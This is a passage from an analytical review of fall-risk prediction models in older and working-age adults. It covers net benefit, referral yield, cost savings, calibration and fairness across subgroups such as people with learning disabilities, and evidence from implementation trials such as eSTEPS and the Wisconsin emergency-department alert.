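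It is fairer to compare eFalls with the frailty category that English practices already have, because few services would choose between contacting everyone and contacting nobody. The published counts allow a rough comparison. Contacting everyone in Wales with moderate or severe frailty would have meant contacting 100,263 people, of whom 11,583 had a fall or fracture. At a 10% threshold, that gives a net benefit of 0.0026. The 0.008 for eFalls almost certainly applies at 10% too, because net benefit normally declines as the threshold rises. The net benefit of eFalls is then about three times that of the frailty category, which is a stronger argument for eFalls than its gain of 0.05 in the c-statistic.

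The Bradford result reverses the comparison. eFalls ranked people better there than in Wales, but its predicted risks were so high that a 10% threshold included too many people who were unlikely to have a recorded fall. Its net benefit was zero or less, which means that at most 10% of the people above the threshold had a recorded fall. Among everyone with severe frailty, 10.5% did. Contacting that whole group would have had a net benefit of 0.0006, which is close to zero but no worse than that of eFalls, which uses 75 predictors.

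Recalibration raised the net benefit without changing how people were ranked. After the correction, a 10% threshold selects roughly the people whose original predicted risk was above 20%. A Bradford service could therefore get almost the same list from the original formula by moving the cut-off to 20%, while still accepting up to nine unnecessary assessments for each useful one. The net benefit after recalibration may be slightly optimistic, because it was measured on the same data used to make the correction.

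The 18% limit leaves little room for a programme that works less well than expected. A service that started with a threshold of 10% would need to raise it to 18% if its programme turned out to be half as effective as expected. However, if Bradford's hospital data miss many falls, some of the assessments that appear unnecessary would have gone to people who did fall, and the true net benefit would be higher.

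These averages also hide large differences between practices. Archer and colleagues found that the model did no better than the alternatives in some Welsh practices, and that recalibration in Bradford did not reduce the variation between practices. Net benefit was lowest among people who were fit or only mildly frail, who had 26% of Bradford's recorded falls and fractures. Few of them would reach a 10% risk, so a service using these thresholds would mostly contact people whose practice had already recorded them as frail.

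*Predicting falls-related admissions in older adults in Alberta, Canada* reports mixed results, with some net benefit at thresholds between 6% and 30%. The high base rate helps to explain the mixed results. Because 9.5% of the people in the study had a recorded fall, contacting all of them has a positive net benefit at any threshold below 9.5%. At a threshold of 6% that net benefit is 0.037, and the model is useful only if it does better. Above 9.5% the model has to beat only zero, the net benefit of contacting no one, but few people have such high risks, so there is less to gain. If the top ten people in every 1,000 had a 45% chance of falling, contacting them would have a net benefit of about 0.002 at a threshold of 30%.

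### From referrals to falls prevented

Net benefit is hard to explain to a clinic manager, who is more likely to want to know how many patients will arrive and how many falls the clinic will prevent. Patterson and colleagues expressed their models' performance in those terms. Their data covered 9,687 emergency department visits, about 52 a week, by patients who went home afterward and had a family doctor in the hospital's network. The falls clinic could take about ten referrals a week.

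The team tested the models on the most recent quarter of the visits. Among the ten patients a week that the random forest ranked highest, about 21% came back with a fall within six months. The team assumed that the clinic would reduce this risk by 38%, so each referral would prevent about 0.21 × 0.38 = 0.08 falls, or one fall for every 12.4 referrals. A perfect model would prevent one fall for every 2.6 referrals, because even a patient who is certain to fall has only a 38% chance of benefiting. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

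| Referrals a week | Referrals per fall prevented | Falls prevented a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 29.9 | 1.3 |

The average for a whole list overstates the benefit of its last few places. Going from 20 to 40 referrals a week would prevent only about one more fall every four weeks, or one for about every 75 additional referrals. A clinic considering an expansion should use that figure, not the average of 29.9 referrals per fall prevented.

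The best model depended on the number of places available. With five referrals a week, a penalised logistic regression needed 10.0 referrals per fall prevented, compared with 12.7 for the random forest, although its AUC was slightly lower (0.77 compared with 0.78). Engstrom takes this as a reason to choose a model by the number of places. This principle is sound, but the test data contained only about 2,400 visits, and the difference between the two models amounts to roughly a dozen patients, so it could easily be due to chance.

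Referring every patient who came in for a fall would have done nearly as well. About 16% of the visits were for a fall, and 17.6% of those patients came back with another. This rule would have filled about eight places a week and, assuming the same 38% reduction, prevented one fall for every 15 referrals. The comparison is rough because the rule's figure comes from all the visits and the model's from the test data alone. The rule would also have missed about two-thirds of the patients who came back with a fall, because they had first come in for something else.

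The 38% reduction comes from PROFET, a randomised trial published in 1999, in which 52% of people fell with usual care and 32% with the programme. The confidence interval for the reduction is 21% to 52%, so the estimate of 12.4 referrals could be anywhere from 9 to 22. PROFET enrolled only people who had come to an emergency department because of a fall, and it counted any fall they reported afterwards. Most of the Wisconsin patients had come for another reason, and the model predicts only falls that bring people back to the same hospital. Patterson's protocol for a later test of the tool again cites 38% as the reduction that referral from an emergency department can achieve.

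The calculation also assumes that every referred patient attends. If only half do, and they benefit as much as the others would have, the clinic needs 25 referrals to prevent one fall. If the effect is also at the low end of PROFET's interval, it needs 45. Engstrom acknowledges these assumptions and notes that the same patient could appear in both the training and test data, which may overstate the models' performance. The hospital cut the predictors from 725 to 15 before putting a model into use, so the published estimates describe a more complex model than the one its staff would see.

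### The savings estimate in Alberta

According to *Predicting falls-related admissions in older adults in Alberta, Canada*, people in the top half of predicted risk accounted for nearly C$60 million in health-system costs related to falls. Based on a simulation using the 2019 data, intervening with the top quarter or top half could save up to C$16 million.

The study's abstract does not state how effective the simulated programme was, how many people took part or what it cost, but the effect it would need can be estimated from the two totals. If the C$16 million is the saving for the top half before paying for the programme, fall costs in that group would have to drop by 27%. That is possible if everyone takes part and the programme works nearly as well as PROFET did. If only half take part, the programme would have to cut participants' fall costs by 53%, more than the upper end of PROFET's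 confidence interval for falls. If the C$16 million is the saving after programme costs, the effect would have to be larger still.

The top half of the 2019 population was about 101,800 people, so their fall costs averaged C$589 each. The table shows how much different effects would save if participants had average costs.

| Reduction in fall costs among participants | Saving if all take part | Saving if half take part | Most the programme can cost per participant without losing money |
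|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | C$22.8 million | C$11.4 million | C$224 |
| 27% | C$16.2 million | C$8.1 million | C$159 |
| 10% | C$6.0 million | C$3.0 million | C$59 |

Even in the best case, C$224 would pay for only a few hours of a professional's time. A full assessment by several clinicians followed by months of exercise classes would probably cost more than it saved. Alberta would also need nearly 200 clinics like the one in Wisconsin, which takes ten people a week, or 520 a year, to see the top half in one year. A programme on that scale would have to be something cheap, such as a group class or a pharmacist's review of medicines, and its effect might well be smaller.

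The financial case is much stronger for the people ranked at highest risk. At most 19,389 people accounted for the C$60 million, so the average cost per person with a recorded fall was at least C$3,100. If falls cost about the same throughout the ranking, someone with a 45% risk has an expected cost of about C$1,400, and a programme that cuts that cost by 27% could spend up to C$375 on them without costing more than it saves. The total saving would be far smaller than C$16 million, because few people have risks that high.

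Ranking by risk may also miss the people whose falls cost the most. One patient may be very likely to make a short emergency visit, while another is less likely to fall but would spend weeks in hospital. *When does machine learning improve readmission prevention in older adults* examined this choice for hospital readmissions, using more than 3 million admissions and a boosted-tree model with an AUC of 0.70, the same as the Alberta model's. Under a fixed budget, both ways of using its predictions to select patients did better than choosing at random, by cost alone or with LACE, a simple score that hospitals use to predict readmission. The results depended on how many patients the budget covered, and when it covered few, the two ways differed in how they balanced finding the patients who would be readmitted against getting the most value for money.

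An estimated saving may not reduce a health system's spending, because a hospital that avoids an admission for a fall will usually give the bed to another patient. Treating that patient is a gain, but it does not pay for the falls programme. The C$60 million also excludes the burden of a fall on the person and their family, so a programme that loses money for the health system could still be worthwhile.

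The falls clinic at Vancouver General Hospital provides more direct evidence on costs. UBC Okanagan's *Fall prevention clinics for older adults provide a strong return on investment* (2026) describes a 12-month analysis in which every dollar spent on the clinic produced "substantial financial and health returns". The clinic's patients have already fallen and are referred there. Spending the same amount on people less likely to fall would prevent fewer falls, so the Vancouver result supports inviting the people at the top of Alberta's ranking much more than it supports inviting the whole top half.

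## Which groups the indices serve less well

Risk thresholds and ranked lists treat people with the same predicted risk alike, which is fair only if the prediction is equally accurate for all of them. If an index understates risk in one group, people in that group are passed over for others who are less likely to fall. The overall c-statistic and observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio can still look good, especially when the group is small.

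### Older people in Wales and Bradford

Archer and colleagues tested eFalls in Bradford separately by sex, area deprivation, body mass index and frailty. The original formula overestimated risk across all four groupings. Its performance was fairly even between men and women and between deprived and better-off areas. Overestimation was most evident among underweight people and people with severe frailty. The table shows how many people in each group had a recorded fall or fracture within a year.

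| Group | Wales | Bradford |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 11,423 of 311,742 (3.7%) | 872 of 37,319 (2.3%) |
| Women | 20,674 of 348,675 (5.9%) | 1,517 of 44,366 (3.4%) |
| Most deprived areas | 5,935 of 85,421 (6.9%) | 625 of 18,600 (3.4%) |
| Least deprived areas | 6,356 of 122,619 (5.2%) | 212 of 7,582 (2.8%) |
| Deprivation unknown | 1,884 of 129,745 (1.5%) | 431 of 17,832 (2.4%) |
| Underweight | 1,750 of 12,642 (13.8%) | 123 of 1,742 (7.1%) |
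| Severely frail | 3,500 of 22,471 (15.6%) | 1,021 of 9,763 (10.5%) |
| Fit | 9,062 of 366,629 (2.5%) | 188 of 32,732 (0.6%) |

The error was largest for severely frail people in percentage points, but it was proportionally larger for fit people. The Welsh rates for each frailty category are a rough guide to what eFalls predicted in Bradford, since combining them gives almost the same average risk as the eFalls predictions. On that basis, the predicted risk for severely frail people was about 5 percentage points too high, or one and a half times the recorded rate. For fit people, it was about 2 points too high, but more than four times the recorded rate.

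The error among the severely frail still matters more to a falls service. Many of their predicted risks are near the thresholds of 10% to 25% that clinicians chose for eFalls, so an error of 5 points changes who gets an invitation. Hardly any fit person has a predicted risk near 10%, with or without the error. The result for underweight people is less certain because only 123 of them had a recorded fall or fracture in Bradford.

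The model performed notably poorly among people with no deprivation score, who made up 20% of older people in Wales and 22% in Bradford. Analysts checking performance by deprivation could easily overlook this, because they might drop anyone whose score is missing. This group may include people who have moved recently or have no settled address, whose care is also more likely to be patchy.

The four characteristics that Archer and colleagues tested do not include ethnicity, although Bradford has a large South Asian population. They also did not test eFalls separately in older people with a learning disability (the British term for an intellectual disability). Among younger adults, the formula's largest known error is in people with a learning disability.

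### Women and people with learning disabilities in Wakefield

Among working-age adults in Wakefield, Chen and colleagues found that eFalls underestimated risk in every group they examined, but by very different amounts.

| Group | People | With a fall or fracture | O/E | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 15,464 | 269 (1.7%) | 1.21 | 0.78 |
| Women | 16,946 | 402 (2.4%) | 2.06 | 0.78 |
| Mental health condition only | 10,828 | 243 (2.2%) | 1.24 | 0.76 |
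| Learning disability only | 1,467 | 129 (8.8%) | 5.72 | 0.70 |
| Both | 304 | 34 (11.2%) | 5.93 | 0.74 |
| Neither | 19,811 | 263 (1.3%) | 1.37 | 0.82 |
| Any learning disability | 1,771 | 163 (9.2%) | 5.76 | 0.71 |

Dividing the number of people with a fall or fracture by the O/E ratio shows that eFalls predicted about 223 among men and 195 among women, an average risk of 1.4% for men and 1.2% for women. That is surprising, because older women in Wales had a much higher recorded rate than older men. The men in Wakefield may have been older or had more recorded illness than the women. A reversed code for sex would produce the same pattern, and the researchers could quickly rule it out by comparing the predictions for a man and a woman with otherwise identical records.

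The formula predicted about 28 falls or fractures among people with a learning disability, but 163 occurred. Allowing for chance, the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) is between roughly 4.9 and 6.7, so chance doesn't explain the error. The average predicted risk was 1.6%, but the recorded rate was 9.2%, close to the 10% at which a service might offer an assessment. For people who also had a mental health condition, the ratio is based on only 34 events and could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 8.

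eFalls does not include learning disability among its 75 predictors. It does include seizures and mobility problems, which are common among people with a learning disability, but these evidently do not account for most of the extra risk. Some of the difference could also arise because more of their falls are recorded. Many live with paid carers, who may be more likely to take them to hospital after a fall.

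The c-statistic of 0.71 for people with a learning disability measures only how well the index ranks them against each other, so it could give the false impression that the ranking is only slightly worse than for everyone else. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, warn that comparing c-statistics between groups can mislead, because they leave out how people in one group rank against people in another. They suggest also measuring how often the model ranks a group member who has the outcome above a non-member who does not.

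eFalls understated risk by a factor of 5.8 among people with a learning disability and by a factor of 1.3 among everyone else. Because a service puts everyone on one list, a person with a learning disability and a predicted risk of 1.6% would appear beside people whose actual risk was about 2%, even though their own was probably closer to 9%. Changing the threshold for the whole population would not correct their position on the list.

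### One correction cannot fit every group

Chen and colleagues state that they applied one correction to every subgroup, but this is implausible because they report an O/E of 1.000 in each. They also report a calibration slope of 1.000 in each, which a single correction could not have produced.

Recalibration multiplies every linear predictor by the same number, b, which here was 1.223, the slope in the whole population. A group whose slope was s before the correction therefore has a slope of s ÷ b afterwards, which equals 1 only if s was 1.223. A single correction would change the slope from 0.763 to 0.62 for people with only a learning disability, and from 1.494 to 1.22 for people with neither a learning disability nor a mental health condition.

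The effect on O/E is harder to calculate exactly because the correction raises high predictions by more than low ones. It multiplied the total number of predicted events by 1.604, and the table uses this figure for each group as a rough approximation.

| Group | Original O/E | O/E after one correction (rough) | Original slope | Slope after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.21 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
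| Women | 2.06 | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| Any learning disability | 5.76 | 3.6 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| No learning disability | 1.30 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.07 |

A health service that read the published figures as the results of one correction would wrongly believe that it had solved the problem for people with a learning disability. Their average prediction would rise only to about 2.6%, less than a third of the recorded rate, and most of them would still get no invitation at a 10% threshold. The service would also start to overestimate risk for men.

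Correcting predictions separately for each subgroup, as the researchers probably did, could give people who belong to several groups more than one predicted risk. A woman with a learning disability and depression could have one predicted risk as a woman, another as someone with a mental health condition and a third as someone with a learning disability. The service would have no principled way to choose between them.

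It would be simpler to estimate one equation with extra terms:

logit(p) = a + b × LP + c × (learning disability) + d × (female)

The Wakefield data contain enough events to estimate these four numbers. The figures above suggest that the learning-disability term would multiply a person's odds by roughly four. Unlike ordinary recalibration, this would move people with a learning disability up the list. It would do little to improve the ranking within that group, so Chen and colleagues reasonably suggest adding predictors specific to learning disability.

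Before installing any such equation, a service should ask for the O/E ratio and number of events in each group, calculated with the exact formula the service will use and on people whose data were not used to fit it.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

Even a model with no calibration error in any group can miss far more falls in one group than in another. The best-known dispute about such differences concerned COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk label. Defenders of COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

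The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out formally. In terms of falls, three of them are:

- Calibration within groups: people with the same predicted risk are equally likely to fall, whichever group they belong to.
- Predictive parity: the share of invited people who fall is the same in each group.
- Error-rate balance: the model identifies the same share of people who will fall in each group (the sensitivity) and wrongly flags the same share of those who will not (the false-positive rate).

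A hypothetical example shows how they conflict. Two groups have 1,000 people each, everyone's predicted risk is exactly right, and a service invites people whose risk is above 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 12% risk | 100 | 400 |
| People with a 2% risk | 900 | 600 |
| People who fall | 30 | 60 |
| People who fall, among those invited | 12 | 48 |
| Share of invited people who fall | 12% | 12% |
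| Sensitivity | 40% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 9% | 37% |

The service treats people with the same risk the same way, but it reaches 80% of the people in group B who will fall and only 40% of those in group A. Most falls in group A happen among the 900 people whose individual risk is low, and the model cannot predict which of them will fall.

Chouldechova shows that this follows from arithmetic. If p is the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of invited people who fall, then:

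false-positive rate = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × sensitivity

The false-positive rate is (0.03 ÷ 0.97) × (0.88 ÷ 0.12) × 0.40, or 9%, for group A and (0.06 ÷ 0.94) × (0.88 ÷ 0.12) × 0.80, or 37%, for group B. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so wherever the score satisfied predictive parity, the two groups had to differ in sensitivity, false-positive rate or both.

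Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity either. The example satisfies both only because everyone above the threshold has the same 12% risk. In a real population, the frailer group would probably have more people with risks of 30% or 40%, so a larger share of its invited members would fall.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that does not depend on a threshold. Their conditions are calibration within each group and two kinds of balance. Average predicted risk should be the same in both groups among people who go on to have the outcome, and also among people who do not. The example meets neither balance condition. People who fall have an average predicted risk of 6% in group A and 10% in group B, and people who do not fall have averages of 2.9% and 5.7%.

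A few lines of algebra explain why the three conditions conflict. Let x be the average predicted risk among people who fall and y the average among those who do not. In a calibrated group, the average prediction for everybody equals the base rate p:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging gives:

p = y ÷ (1 − x + y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The exception is a perfect model, where x is 1 and y is 0. The right-hand side is then 0 ÷ 0, so the base rates can differ. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to any way of assigning risks, so replacing boosted trees with a regression or a nurse's judgement would not avoid it.

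Which condition to give up depends on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova analyses harm in courts, where a high score can mean a longer sentence and a false positive does serious damage. In a falls service, a false positive leads to an unnecessary assessment. Missing someone who will fall is the more serious error, so the difference in sensitivity is more troubling here than the difference in false positives.

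Equalising the sensitivity would nevertheless have substantial drawbacks. To reach 80% in group A, the service would have to invite 600 of the 900 people with a 2% risk. Only 12 of them would fall, so the service would carry out 49 unnecessary assessments for each useful one, whereas a 10% threshold implies that it accepts nine unnecessary assessments for each useful one. Group A's false-positive rate would also rise to 70%, well above group B's 37%. Alternatively, the service could reduce sensitivity in group B to 40% by turning away 200 people with a 12% risk, but 24 of them would fall and nobody in group A would benefit.

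For a service that offers help, calibration within groups is therefore the more sensible first requirement. Low sensitivity in one group is still worth investigating, because the records may hold too little information about those people. A better predictor could pick out some of the 18 people in group A who fall despite a predicted risk of 2%. A service could also offer people below the threshold something cheap, such as advice or a group class.

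### The cost of building fairness into the training

Developers can instead try to make the model satisfy a fairness criterion while they train it. Pfohl and colleagues added a penalty to ordinary training, so that the procedure minimised:

prediction error + λ × R

R measures how much the predictions differ between groups, either among everyone or among people with the same outcome. A larger λ makes the groups' predictions more similar but less accurate.

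The team tested the penalty in increasing steps on 25 combinations of database, clinical outcome and demographic characteristic. Performance within the groups declined on several measures in almost every case. The effects on fairness in calibration and in ranking varied across combinations, so a penalty that narrowed one kind of difference did not reliably narrow the others.

These results weigh against using such penalties in a fall-risk index, at least by default. If one group has a higher risk, forcing its predictions towards those of the other group makes them wrong. A patient is unlikely to benefit from a less accurate prediction just because other people's predictions have also become less accurate. Pfohl and colleagues argue that the fairness criteria take no account of why health differs between groups or what a service does with the prediction, and that developers still need to study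 both.

### When the records miss one group's falls

All of these criteria compare predictions with recorded outcomes. If the records miss more falls in one group than in another, a model can meet every criterion and still understate that group's risk.

The standard example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It predicted each patient's future cost as a measure of need. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups, so comparing its predictions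 with actual costs would not have revealed the disparity.

A year later, Pfohl and colleagues concluded that, in general, fairness criteria can mislead when the recorded outcome is a biased substitute for the outcome that matters. A recorded fall is a better measure of need than cost because it refers to the right event, but a fall is recorded only if the person goes to hospital and the fall is coded.

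Suppose 1,000 people in a city and 1,000 in a remote district each have a 10% chance of a serious fall. Hospital records capture 90% of the falls in the city but only 60% in the remote district, where some people recover at home or see a local nurse. The records then show 90 falls in the city and 60 in the district.

If the model uses place of residence, it will predict a risk of 9% in the city and 6% in the district. Both match the records exactly, so the O/E ratio is 1 in each place. At a threshold of 8%, the service would invite everyone in the city and nobody in the district, although both groups have the same need.

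If the model does not use location, it will predict a 7.5% risk for everyone. An analyst would find an O/E of 1.2 in the city and 0.8 in the district, and conclude that the model overestimates risk in the district. Recalibrating each place separately would lower the district's predictions to 6%, even further below the true 10%. Recalibrating eFalls in Bradford could similarly cause it to underestimate risk among severely frail people.

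Poor access to care does not always reduce the number of recorded falls, because people who struggle to see a family doctor may go to an emergency department instead, and their falls then count in an index such as eFalls. In Wales, the recorded rate was 6.9% in the most deprived areas and 5.2% in the least deprived, but some of that gap could come from greater use of emergency departments in deprived areas. The O/E ratio cannot distinguish a difference in falls from a difference in where people seek help.

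Hip fractures can help show whether the records miss more falls in some groups than in others. Nearly everyone who breaks a hip needs hospital treatment, so records of hip fractures depend less on access to care than records of minor injuries do. If two groups break their hips at the same rate but one has far fewer other recorded falls, the records are probably missing some of that group's falls. This comparison is imperfect because bone strength differs between ethnic groups and between men and women. Researchers could also survey a sample from each group about falls in the past year, or have trained reviewers read hospital notes, as Patterson and colleagues did, but compare the results by group. A review of notes would still miss falls that didn't lead to a hospital visit.

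### Whether to use ethnicity and deprivation as predictors

The unequal recording of falls also affects whether an index should include a person's ethnicity or the deprivation of their area. QRISK2, the heart-disease score, uses both. Chen and colleagues list neither among the predictors in eFalls, while Yan and Tsaftaris include area deprivation in their Lothian regression.

The main argument for including terms for groups in a model is accuracy. Suppose one group has worse access to family doctors, so many of its members have undiagnosed illnesses. Among people with no recorded illness, 5% of that group might fall, compared with 3% of everyone else. A model without a term for the group would give all these people the same prediction, somewhere between 3% and 5%, and would understate the group's risk. Adding the term would correct this.

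In the example of the city and the remote district, however, the same kind of term does harm. There, falls are missing from the records, and a term for place of residence lowers the district's predictions from 7.5% to 6%. The effect of a group term therefore depends on whether illnesses or falls are missing. In practice, poor access to care probably causes both to go missing, so the term could help or harm overall.

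There are other objections to including ethnicity and deprivation in an index. Ethnic categories are broad, so a term for "Asian" would give the same adjustment to people with very different histories and health. Ethnicity is also often missing from health records. A deprivation score describes an area, so it can understate the deprivation of a poor person in a rich neighbourhood. Some patients may object to their ethnicity affecting the care they are offered, even if the change is in their favour.

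Leaving out the variables that name a group does not make a model neutral. Diagnoses, medicines and past hospital use differ between groups, so a model can still reproduce much of a group difference. The conflict between the fairness criteria also arises in the risk assignments that Kleinberg and colleagues analysed, which do not use group membership.

Capodici and colleagues describe a growing movement to remove race and ethnicity from medical algorithms, and argue that developers could make models considerably fairer by adding more social determinants of health, such as education and employment. The argument is plausible because these factors are closer to the causes of poor health than race and ethnicity are, but the evidence they give is thin. They cite a neural network from Iran that used age, gender, education and employment but not race, and had an accuracy of 91%. The study included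 only 200 people, and overall accuracy does not show whether a model works equally well for different groups.

The eFalls results suggest that adding a deprivation term to the formula may bring little benefit. Without one, performance was fairly even between deprived and better-off areas, presumably because the illnesses and medicines in the formula already account for much of the difference in risk. The eFalls studies provide no comparable evidence for ethnicity. It is reasonable to leave ethnicity out of the formula until someone has checked how completely the records capture each group's falls, but still to collect it, because nobody can test a model's performance by ethnicity without it.

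### Missing checks, and the Alberta model

Few developers seem to carry out such tests. Capodici and colleagues reviewed 19 machine-learning studies and found that "insufficient fairness assessments" and a lack of transparent reporting were common gaps. Researchers in high-income countries published 16 of the 19, and the reviewers call for validation in more diverse populations.

*Predicting falls-related admissions in older adults in Alberta, Canada* is one of the 19 studies. Its abstract gives no results by sex, income or ethnicity, or for Indigenous people or rural residents. The last two omissions matter in a province with many First Nations and Métis communities and large areas far from a major hospital.

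The model scores only people with an earlier hospital admission, which could add to the problem. An older person who lives hours from a hospital, or who avoids hospitals because of past mistreatment, is less likely to have been an inpatient and so less likely to get a score. Comparing O/E across groups would not reveal this, because people without a score are not in the data.

Regional differences in hospital records are hard to interpret, as research from the neighbouring province of Saskatchewan shows. *Differences in fall injury hospitalization and related survival rates among older adults* reports that, between 1995/96 and 2004/05, the odds of hospitalisation for a fall injury were 13% lower for rural residents than for urban ones, and 42% lower for people in the north. The analysis covered 30,757 people or admissions, too few to be all the older people in the province, so it probably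 included only those in hospital with an injury. If so, the odds might be lower only because road and farm accidents cause a larger share of injuries outside the cities. Even a lower rate in the whole population could mean either fewer falls or fewer falls that reach a hospital.

Jin, Lalonde and colleagues (2015), in *Injury Hospitalizations Due to Unintentional Falls among the Aboriginal Population*, examined hospitalisations for falls among Indigenous people in British Columbia from 1991 to 2010. Checking the Alberta model's calibration for Indigenous residents would need a reliable and agreed way to identify them in the records, but sample size should not be an obstacle. The 2019 data contain 19,389 fall-related events, and 200 events in a group would be enough to estimate its O/E ratio to within about 14%.

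## Whether the tools change care and prevent falls

Even a fall-risk index that ranks people well and gives accurate probabilities in every group prevents falls only if someone sees the score and offers help, the patient accepts it, and the help works. Patterson and colleagues, who built the Wisconsin emergency-department models, likewise note that accurate predictions do not improve outcomes unless they lead to an effective treatment.

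### From a score to a prevented fall

Suppose an index flags 1,000 people whose average risk of falling within a year is 20%, so 200 of them would fall. The percentages in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Share who get through it | People left | Falls expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index flags them | – | 1,000 | 200 |
| A clinician sees the score | 80% | 800 | 160 |
| The clinician offers a programme | 40% | 320 | 64 |
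| The person takes part | 50% | 160 | 32 |

If the programme prevents a quarter of falls among people who take part, it prevents 8 of their 32 falls. This reduces falls in the whole flagged group by only 4%, from 200 to 192. The benefit would be even smaller if the people who declined were the ones most likely to fall.

A better model would add little here. If it found people with an average risk of 22%, the programme would prevent 8.8 falls instead of 8. The programme would prevent 16 falls if clinicians offered it to 80% of the people whose scores they saw.

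Clinics can easily overlook the first steps after a fall-risk result arrives. In Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026), Deepak Gaddipati, founder of the sensor company VirtuSense, reports that when a result first reached a clinic, staff had to work out who should talk to the patient, what should happen next and who would be responsible if nothing happened.

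One Colorado health system gives the fall-risk result to the patient instead. Its 17 emergency departments already screened for fall risk, but patients rarely learned the result. *Development and Health System Deployment of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Chatbot Intervention* describes how high-risk patients now go home with a QR code that opens a chatbot, which points them to free or cheap prevention programmes nearby. No clinician has to decide whether to act on the result, but the patient has to scan the code and then sign up. The departments identify high-risk patients from nurses' screening questions, not a predictive model. The chatbot's effect is still under study, and DecenTrialz's *ALERT-ED* lists a planned enrolment of 20,700 patients.

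### eSTEPS, a prompt to prescribe exercise

The best recent evidence that a tool in the health record can reduce falls comes from eSTEPS (Electronic Strategies for Tailored Exercise to Prevent Falls), a trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026. The trial randomised primary care practices to usual care or to a tool that helped doctors prescribe a ten-minute home programme of strength and balance exercises.

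Live Well News' *Exercise prompt in health records linked to 9% fewer falls* (2026) reports that the trial covered 22 practices and 11,945 patients at risk of falling. Over two years, 32% of patients in the practices with the tool fell, compared with 34.5% in the others. Fall injuries dropped slightly, mainly among people aged 76 and over, and deaths did not change. The university's announcement, *Study Finds Electronic Health Record Tool Can Help Reduce Falls* (Grover and Burt, 2026), describes the results more strongly, as "significantly fewer falls and fall-related injuries".

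The difference in coded falls was clear only after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. That calls for some caution, but it is not surprising in a trial with so few practices. Patients in the same practice resemble each other, so 11,945 patients from 22 practices provide much less information than 11,945 unrelated people would. If just 0.5% of the variation in falls lay between practices, the 95% interval for the unadjusted difference would run from about 6 percentage points fewer people falling to 1 point more.

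Only 22% of patients received an exercise prescription. If prescriptions produced the whole 2.5-point difference, they lowered those patients' risk by about 11 points, or a third. That is almost as large as the 38% reduction in PROFET, where patients had a full assessment, and it seems a lot for ten minutes of exercise at home. Nobody tracked who did the exercises. The tool may also have helped patients without a prescription, for example by prompting their doctors to discuss falls. Or the two groups of practices may have differed from the start.

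eSTEPS tells us little about predictive models. Patients in both groups qualified by screening positive for fall risk at their annual wellness visit, according to the trial's listing on MedPath. The summary on Syfrah, another trial-listing site, does include a machine-learning algorithm among the planned components, and several of the same researchers had worked with Song and colleagues on the model that predicted fall injuries better than screening questions did. But everyone in the comparison had already screened positive, so the trial cannot show whether an algorithm would have chosen patients who benefited more.

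Reisler, Dykes and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Strategies for Tailored Exercise to Prevent Falls*, followed the same tools through their first year in a Texas health system. Staff asked 26,004 older patients whether they had fallen at least twice in the past year, whether a fall had injured them, and whether they feared falling because of problems with walking or balance. Answering yes to any question triggered an alert to the clinician, and 5,891 patients (22.6%) did so. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the tools affected falls, but it shows at which steps patients dropped out.

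The alert appeared for 5,458 of these patients. Clinicians cancelled or deferred it for 3,538 and judged another 256 unsuitable for exercise. They connected the remaining 1,664 (30.5%) to exercise, although 238 were already doing it. The record system could not show whether the other 1,426 got a physiotherapy referral or an exercise leaflet. In December 2023, while a programming error made the alert appear at the wrong visits, the share connected to exercise dropped to 21.1%.

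Differences between individual clinicians accounted for about 30% of the variation in who was connected. Men and people with more illnesses were less likely to be connected. People with recent falls were more likely to be connected than those who only feared falling. Clinicians may therefore be least likely to act on high-risk people who have not yet fallen, the group an index is supposed to add.

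### A machine-learning alert in Wisconsin

The University of Wisconsin project put a predictive model into use. When a clinician prepares to discharge a patient the model rates as high-risk, an alert recommends referral to the falls clinic. The first emergency department started using it in February 2022 and the second that September. Hekman, Cochran and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool*, report how many patients got through each step by April 2023.

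| Step | Texas (three questions) | Wisconsin (machine learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert shown | 5,458 patients | 1,326 visits |
| Clinician acted | 1,664 (30%) | 394 referrals (30%) |
| Patient booked an appointment | Not measured | 45 of 339 people referred (13%) |

Clinicians acted on about three in ten alerts in both places. In Wisconsin, most of the patients they referred never booked an appointment. The researchers had expected at least half of these patients to attend, and the clinic estimates that 80% of those referred by other doctors do. The researchers have since changed how staff describe the programme and follow up with patients, and they report some improvement.

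The earlier estimate of one fall prevented for every 12.4 referrals assumed that everyone attended. If all 45 people who booked attended, had a 21% risk and benefited as much as PROFET's participants, the clinic would prevent between three and four falls, or about one for every 94 people referred.

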